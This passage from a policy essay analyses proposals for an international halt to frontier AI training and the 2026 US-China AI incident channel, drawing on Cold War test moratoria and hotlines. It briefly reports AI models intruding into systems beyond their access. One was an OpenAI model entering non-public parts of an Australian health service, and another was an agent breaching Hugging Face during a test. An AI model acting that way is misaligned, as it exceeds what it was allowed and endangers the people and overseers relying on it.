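If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, a leader that thinks it has a 75% chance of winning would prefer the agreement once it put the risk of racing above 11%. A leader that thought it had a 90% chance would prefer to race unless it put the risk above 26%. A rival with a 10% chance would prefer the agreement even if the race were safe. Whether the leader signs could therefore depend on the size of its lead, or on what each government believes about that lead.

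The Cold War rivals were more evenly matched in the ways that mattered most. By 1972 each had an ocean-going navy and spy ships that the other could harass, and each could have destroyed the other with nuclear weapons. But they were never equal. By the end of 1958, when both paused nuclear testing, the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and had several times as many warheads. That pause is therefore a useful precedent for a halt that preserves one side's lead.

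Another difference is that governments owned the navies, and admirals could order their captains to keep clear, whereas most AI chips belong to companies that bought them to make money. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. If the owners of a $35 billion data centre spread its cost over five years, each idle day would waste about $19 million, before counting lost sales. A halt to training would cost less than a complete shutdown, because the owners could use the chips to serve customers instead.

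A chip lock would also affect many companies that have never trained a frontier model. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its chips among its AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. If the licences lapsed, all three would lose service.

MIRI's draft leaves the chips in private hands, which would make it easier for companies to accept but give governments less direct control. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move chips into monitored sites using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. This could be extremely expensive if a halt made the chips less valuable and their owners demanded the price from before the halt.

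### Staying ready to resume

The superpowers kept on standby the ability to resume nuclear testing, but they never built a shared means of stopping each other's tests.

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in late 1958 rested on separate declarations by the three governments that then had nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice before it did. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

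On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with about two days' notice. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest ever. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun during the moratorium. The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. The country with less testing experience had ended the moratorium, and it benefited for several months from being better prepared. Berlin and the French tests also influenced the decision, so this is only modest evidence that the side that is behind will break a halt first.

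In a broadcast in March 1962, President Kennedy ruled out another moratorium without inspections. He also doubted that a country could stay ready. He argued that leading scientists would not keep preparing experiments that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not remain fully alert while waiting for someone else to break an agreement.

Eighteen months later, Kennedy's government promised to try to stay ready to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had made their support for the 1963 partial test ban depend on four safeguards. The United States would continue testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, improve its ability to detect violations, and keep the facilities it needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on these points, and it approved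 the treaty by 80 votes to 19. For years afterwards the United States kept Johnston Island in the Pacific available for atmospheric tests that never took place. It attached similar conditions to its support for a complete test ban in the 1990s.

The safeguards made restraint politically possible because senators could vote for the treaty without feeling they had left the country helpless if it failed. They also gave the weapons laboratories money and a continuing purpose, which may have made a complete ban harder to achieve.

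Governments that agreed to halt AI would probably want the same insurance. They could store chips without locks, or buy as many as possible before a halt began. MIRI's draft addresses some of this. Its council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that factories replaced old chips without building up large reserves. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. MIRI also expects hidden stocks to lose value as chips wear out and newer designs overtake them. However, outdated chips can still compute, and if a halt also froze chip design, as MIRI intends, a hoard would stay competitive for longer.

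Stockpiling may not be necessary. Johnston Island was useful only for something the treaty had banned, so keeping it ready cost money and brought in none. During a halt, AI companies would still run, maintain and expand their data centres because serving customers would be profitable. A site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about three weeks. Kennedy's difficulty with idle scientists would also be milder, since companies would still employ engineers to run their models, though research skills might fade during a long halt.

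Commercial AI would therefore give countries the ability to resume after a halt with almost no extra effort, and those with the most data centres would have the most of it. Halting needs new hardware, new laws and the cooperation of rivals, so governments that did not plan for it would be much better prepared to end a halt than to begin one.

### What starts a halt and what ends it

A standby arrangement needs a rule for when to use it. A limit in FLOP is easy to state but is a poor measure of danger. Tests of what a model can do measure danger more directly, but developers and governments can dispute the results, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Their draft would let the head of its technical body tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

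An ordinary brake requires governments to agree to stop. If chips instead run on expiring licences that every key holder must sign, governments must keep agreeing to continue, and a deadlock stops everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, the chips can keep running despite a deadlock. The choice of rule therefore settles who wins when governments disagree, before anyone knows what the disagreement will be about.

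The end of a halt raises the same difficulty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how nine agreements, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, handle termination. None sets out criteria for ending the agreement entirely because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for time limits or for a country that wants to leave early. A halt that developers expect to end when AI is safe would need such criteria.

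Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a limit on training, and most would give somebody an advantage. If the limit rose after a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident. If it rose only once a global AI project existed, a country whose membership was essential could keep the halt in force by refusing to join. Companies that expected a fixed term to end on schedule would use it to prepare to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

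Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely continue. If governments hadn't agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the halt by two years or let it expire. A government that preferred to race could therefore wait for the term to run out. MIRI's draft has no end date, and its council would have to agree before any limits could change permanently, so one of the two leading powers could prolong the halt by refusing.

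Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The figure is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started building a data centre, members would need to be free to resume before that country finished. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take twelve months to build, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

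The calculation applies to an outsider that has no data centre yet. It is much less reassuring about a departing member with a large commercial industry, which would already have its data centres. That country could prepare its code and data during the four months and begin training the day after they ended. MIRI's draft addresses this by requiring twelve months' notice and making the departing country surrender its large clusters or render them inoperable under supervision. Even then, the country could face Protective Actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might lead a government to conclude that it could never really leave, and it might prefer not to join.

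Finke assumes that members don't hold the keys to each other's chips, and so would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If they did hold the keys, a right to withdraw would mean little, because the others could stop a departing country's chips as soon as it left.

### Is an unused capacity neutral?

Barnett and Scher are right that building the means to halt AI doesn't commit a government to using them, but those means can still favour one side while unused. A message link is close to neutral, since both sides gain the same ability to talk. With a register of chips, each side learns something new about the other even if no halt is ever ordered, and the side with more to hide reveals the most.

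A mutual veto over AI would change the relationship between states as soon as it worked. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use one regularly, but they value the leverage it would give countries that are behind to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. That leverage is a good reason for China to want a veto and for the United States to refuse one. If Washington alone could shut down the chips that American companies design, the United States would have the advantage instead.

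Both sides can accept an arrangement that isn't neutral. The Incidents at Sea agreement left out submarines to suit the Americans and later protected merchant ships to suit the Soviet Union. An American president might accept a Chinese veto over some kinds of training if the alternative was Chinese sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that China might expect to lose its place as a great power if the United States built superintelligence alone. But such a deal would be a bargain over power, and its supporters would have to defend it as one rather than as a harmless precaution.

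The version closest to neutral would let each government control its own switch. Each would have the legal power and the equipment to stop training on its own territory, and its rivals would have instruments to confirm that it had done so. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that locked everyone's chips to a common set of rules. Under verification, if one country cheated, the others could respond at once. With locked chips, a country that secretly learned to unlock its own could get ahead while its rivals were still working out how to unlock theirs.

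Domestic switches would not let anyone else stop a government that decided to break the agreement. The parties to the nuclear test bans accepted that weakness because they could resume testing themselves if someone cheated. Resuming AI development in response to cheating would restore the balance of power, but it would also bring back the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.

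## Will the United States and China accept such arrangements?

Any standby halt arrangement would require American and Chinese officials to answer each other's questions quickly, probably while each government suspected the other of cheating. The two governments have had crisis communication links since 1998, but the Chinese side has often failed to answer. They nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to add a link for AI.

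### Calls that nobody answered

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, it gave captains and pilots no rules to follow. Three months later Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, and Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister, announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. American officials also wanted a military link, which the two countries agreed to in February 2008, according to a history of these channels in War on the Rocks, a defence publication.

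China did not answer American calls on the presidential link in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan island. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists both failures and adds that a call on the military link requires 48 hours' notice. China did not use the military link in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, or during the balloon affair of 2023.

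On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the sort of accident that the 1998 meetings should have made easier to handle. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days while ordinary diplomats slowly settled the matter, and released them after the American ambassador delivered a letter of regret.

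In 2014 the two governments agreed on rules of conduct for encounters between their warships, and in 2015 they added a section on aircraft. These rules cover much of what the 1972 agreement does, but Chinese pilots don't seem to have become more careful. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that, by its own count and judgement, Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in about two years, more than in the previous decade.

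China has also cancelled meetings to show displeasure. After Pelosi's visit it called off three sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings under the 1998 agreement, which resumed only in April 2024. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews even in the early 1980s, and Soviet admirals valued them. Chinese leaders seem to think that Washington wants the talks more than they do, which would let them punish Washington by suspending the talks while losing little themselves.

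Chinese officers sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Like Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, this was reassurance the other side wanted. The calls that went unanswered came when China felt wronged and its leaders had probably not yet decided what to say. China would be in much the same position if the United States called to warn that an AI system had broken into Chinese computers.

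### A seat belt for a speeding driver

Many Chinese officials also object to crisis rules in principle. The United States regularly sends ships and aircraft close to China's coast to gather intelligence and to assert rights of passage that Beijing disputes. Rules that make encounters between the two militaries safer also make these patrols easier to continue. American officials say they have heard the rules compared to seat belts for speeding drivers. In Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, similarly said that the dangerous encounters all happened near China, and advised other countries to look after their own waters and airspace.

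The United States replies that international law permits the patrols and that they will continue whatever China does. On this view, refusing safety rules won't stop the patrols and only raises the chance that someone will die, as a Chinese pilot did in the 2001 collision. The record since then supports the American view, because neither the collision nor later intercepts ended the patrols. But China's position isn't irrational, because a government that can't forbid the patrols may still hope to make them riskier.

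The Soviet Union had more to gain than China from safety rules because Soviet spy ships and aircraft operated near American forces worldwide. For years China's navy stayed mostly near home, so the rules would mainly have protected visiting American forces. That is changing as Chinese ships appear off Alaska and Hawaii. Not all Chinese officers reject the Cold War model, either. Zhou Bo cited the 1972 agreement with approval before he retired from the army and joined Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

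The objection applies to AI with little change. American companies lead, so Beijing could think that a hotline for explaining AI accidents would let the United States keep racing with less risk of a clash. PauseAI's members similarly worry about preparations for a halt that leave developers free to carry on. If the Chinese government mainly wanted the United States to slow down, it should prefer a halt to a hotline. So far, however, Chinese officials have been at least as suspicious of limits as of safety rules.

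### A trap, or a trade negotiation

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the danger of AI escaping human control. According to four people who attended, the Chinese officials treated this as an academic question and soon turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". This account and the quotation come from *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

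The talks still led to an agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping, reached in Peru in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up anything it wanted, since neither planned to hand such decisions to a machine. Sullivan has continued to argue, in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that the two countries need to talk precisely because their competition is intense.

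The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* offers two explanations for the Chinese suspicion. One is the belief that arms control negotiations contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The other is that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into taking shared responsibility for avoiding catastrophe. The essay claims that the superpowers' nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance before that crisis. This is slightly too strong, because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections there. But neither superpower had much to lose in Antarctica, so the exception weakens the argument only slightly.

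Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few weeks before the visit, three Americans outside government had travelled to China to raise the danger of losing control of AI. Their account of the trip is *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit. One of the three, Mark Beall, had urged Congress a year earlier to make America dominant in AI.

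Different officials ran the new dialogue from those who ran the 2024 one. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators on both sides were now coordinating the AI talks. Their repeated meetings had given the two governments a fairly stable channel, and the commentary predicted that the talks would move towards export controls and the governance of models. Under this arrangement, powerful officials discuss AI regularly, but disputes over tariffs could disrupt the talks. The naval reviews of the Cold War lasted partly because admirals kept them separate from other disputes.

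### One agreement, two descriptions

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The weekend before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

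The two governments then announced the result in different terms. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and had agreed to create a communication channel "for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets the two governments' sentences side by side, and they are otherwise almost identical. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI", as did its news agency, Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

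The difference in names may be harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers have long used the term for systems far more capable than people, and no incident involving such a system has ever happened. An official deciding whether to report a malfunctioning drone would need to know which meaning applied. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan points out, and the Chinese sentence doesn't either.

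The Chinese foreign ministry's statement included a third commitment, that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. Wu describes the statement as a single page with few details.

Neither government presented the September agreement as a step towards limiting AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Earlier in the month he had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to help America. Each side suspected that the other's talk of slowing down was a trick. A channel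 for warnings avoids that suspicion because it does not slow either side down.

Before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders to slow AI, but also against ruling it out. The September texts fit that forecast well, since they don't commit either government to slowing AI but do restart official contact that had lapsed since 2024.

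### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. Each government would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

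Much of this agenda was American. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that China's public summary mentioned neither testing before release nor human authority. By then, more than seven weeks after the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

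Bessent described the alerts as covering a government's own models. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital. It is unclear whether Beijing would have to report the attack, or would even know about it. On a strict reading, the alerts would not cover Ruhl's example of a rogue system trained in a third country.

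Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum gathered on 18 and 19 November. On his return, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He said in the same sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second wording is much narrower and would leave considerable room for autonomous weapons in smaller engagements.

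Either version would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but would be hard to check. An outside observer who sees a missile launched can't tell whether an officer considered the decision or just pressed a button when the software recommended it. The agreement is therefore another promise that rivals can make without accepting inspectors. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Reuters' account of the interview mentions no progress on the incident channel.

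### A near miss with a human in the loop

The Moscow–Washington hotline followed a crisis that had brought the Soviet Union and the United States close to nuclear war. No AI disaster between the United States and China preceded the 2026 channel, but at least one alarming episode did. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and they began planning to intercept the ship. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, a few days before Xi arrived.

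An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model worked under direct human supervision and that the plan was to stop the ship by force. He thinks the plan could have led to a war between nuclear powers. That was possible, though an attempt to board the ship would have left both governments several chances to step back.

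The new agreements would probably not have helped. A person supervised the model that generated the report, and other people planned the operation, so the rule Bessent described was already satisfied. The incident channel would not have carried a warning either, because the officers planning the interception believed they had good intelligence and didn't know they were dealing with an AI failure. Asking Beijing what the ship was carrying might have helped, over any link that somebody answered. This is a reason to prefer a channel with a broad purpose, and it makes the planned military memorandum at least as important as the AI one.

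Other incidents in 2026 didn't set the two states against each other. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In another case, an OpenAI agent got into the American company Hugging Face's systems during a test, and defenders contained it with the help of a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, takes the second episode as evidence that the two countries need each other when AI fails unexpectedly. It illustrates the value of cooperation better than a near war would, but it may be less persuasive to a frightened president.

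### The 2026 channel beside the 1963 hotline

The hotline could work without a definition of an incident because the leaders themselves would decide when to write. The AI channel also lacks a definition, but if it is to carry alerts, officials far below the president will need a threshold to recognise an event as reportable and send word before the other side draws its own conclusions.

Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, treats Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a useful example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so either government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

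The hotline entered service ten weeks after its signing. The AI channel has been slower to take shape, though the comparison is a little unfair because the negotiators of 1963 had settled the engineering before they signed and specified the circuits and machines in an annex. The September announcement looks more like the Soviet agreement in April 1963 that there should be a link.

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed 2026) compares the AI channel with the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987. Governments use those centres to report their own actions, and they know about their own missiles. Frontier AI, however, belongs to companies, and American law mostly lets them decide whether to show their models to the government. Officials learned of some of the 2026 intrusions only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. A president can hardly warn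 Beijing of an accident within minutes if the American company involved hasn't yet told Washington.

Domestic reporting rules for AI companies would improve such a channel more than better telephones would. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, goes further and concludes that the channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That is an overstatement, since a partial warning can still prevent a wrong guess. Reporting rules would also help with a halt, because a government that doesn't know what its companies are training can't assure another government that they have stopped.

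Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies and universities understand the frontier systems, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. She proposes starting with designated AI emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into more formal crisis mechanisms as the dialogue matures. She would have them handle problems including unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious cyber events and large failures in critical infrastructure.

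Neither government's September announcement provides for one side to ask the other to stop a training run, or requires the other to answer if asked. The channel is for warnings, though a president could use it to propose a halt.

### Chip rules in the same week

On Monday 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen gathering opened, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy under licence. Bessent said they were ordering few while China built up its own industry.

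Xiao had warned against almost exactly this in September, when she advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. She also criticised her own side for calling for substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda, which left the Americans to set most of the terms. The presidents still met and reached an understanding on military AI, which is some evidence that agreements that require little of either side can survive a chip dispute. More demanding agreements would be less likely to survive one, and bad feeling is not the only reason.

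Most plans for a halt rely on a register of AI chips, which would require China to disclose any restricted chips it had obtained. Under MIRI's draft, Washington would see the register, and American investigators could use it to identify those chips and trace who had supplied them. As long as the export controls stand, Beijing has good reason to regard a request for a register as an attempt to enforce them. An amnesty for chips already in China might remove part of the problem, but it would reward smuggling, and Congress would be hard to persuade.

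The controls may also weaken the tools for carrying out a halt. When a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre, the owner has at least some idea of how much computing the company buys. That information is lost if the company moves to Chinese chips in China. A separate Chinese supply chain would also make it harder to limit AI by watching a few factories in countries friendly to the United States. Bessent thought that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, in which case these tools would weaken slowly.

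Supporters of the chip controls see them as leverage, because Washington could offer to relax them. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. Trading access to chips for inspections could work, but Washington has shown no sign of wanting to make that trade. After Shenzhen, Bessent expected the government to put the "proper chip restrictions" in place. China would also have to believe that the restrictions would end once it had let inspectors in.

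### What might follow the channel

Hopes for the channel vary with what people want from AI policy. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to use their dialogue to seriously discuss pacing frontier AI. The think tank has close ties to the Democratic Party, and the Trump administration was unlikely to adopt the suggestion as it stood. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers. It warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, and points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

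The two think tanks disagree about whether limits are desirable, but both assume that talks can lead to them. The hotline's history only weakly supports that assumption, since the superpowers had to negotiate their later arms treaties separately. Kratsios therefore probably worries more about "drift" than he needs to. Even Xiao, who wants the dialogue to grow, describes a path from contact points to better crisis communication. Her suggestions include shared methods for evaluating models and regular meetings of a technical working group, but not inspections.

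Those technical meetings could still help a future halt. Officials who have compared tests of dangerous abilities would find it easier to agree on what should trigger a halt, and engineers who know each other could design instruments that both sides trust. The most useful details may be secret, as with inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even these.

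Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body informed by the maritime consultations of 1998. They think Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks have existed for 28 years, but China cancelled them in 2022 during a crisis over Taiwan, when they might have been most useful. They later resumed. A similar body for AI could do valuable work in calm years and still fail in an emergency.

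*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for a new line because of the faults in the existing ones. Their staff lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, calls take too long to arrange, and the two governments have no shared definitions to fall back on. New staff and procedures could correct all of these faults. But political quarrels have also decided whether anyone answers, and no technical design can prevent a government from ignoring a call.

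Regular use of the channel might make silence less likely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for a habit of talking before an emergency. A line reserved for disasters would be much easier to neglect than one that carried routine notices every week, because Beijing would have to break off something useful to make a point, and Washington would notice the silence at once.

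The AI channel's first political test may come soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle their tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Bessent has been central to both the trade talks and the AI channel. If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue, as it did the military talks in 2022, before either side has used the channel to send a warning. Beijing would lose little by doing so.
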